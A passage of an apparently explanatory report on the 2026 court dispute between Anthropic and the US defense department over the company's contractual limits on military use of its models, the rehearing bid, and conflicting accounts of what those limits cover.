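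Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the department, arguing that a vendor creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. Another argument for the department is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's executives. But 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that the department had decided first and found its reasons later. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also warned that the ruling could discourage other developers from adopting safeguards.

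A contractual limit helps accountability in one way, because a company can publish it, whereas many military rules are secret. But a vendor would probably struggle to check whether the military was respecting the limit inside a classified system. It might have to rely on the department's assurances, much as a bank relies on a vendor's assurances about a credit model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Such requests rarely succeed, however. Unless the court changes its decision, the department can keep excluding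 Anthropic's products from its contracts, while the California ruling still blocks the broader ban.

The two sides also describe the limits differently. On 20 November, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two uses Anthropic names. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The same article cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.
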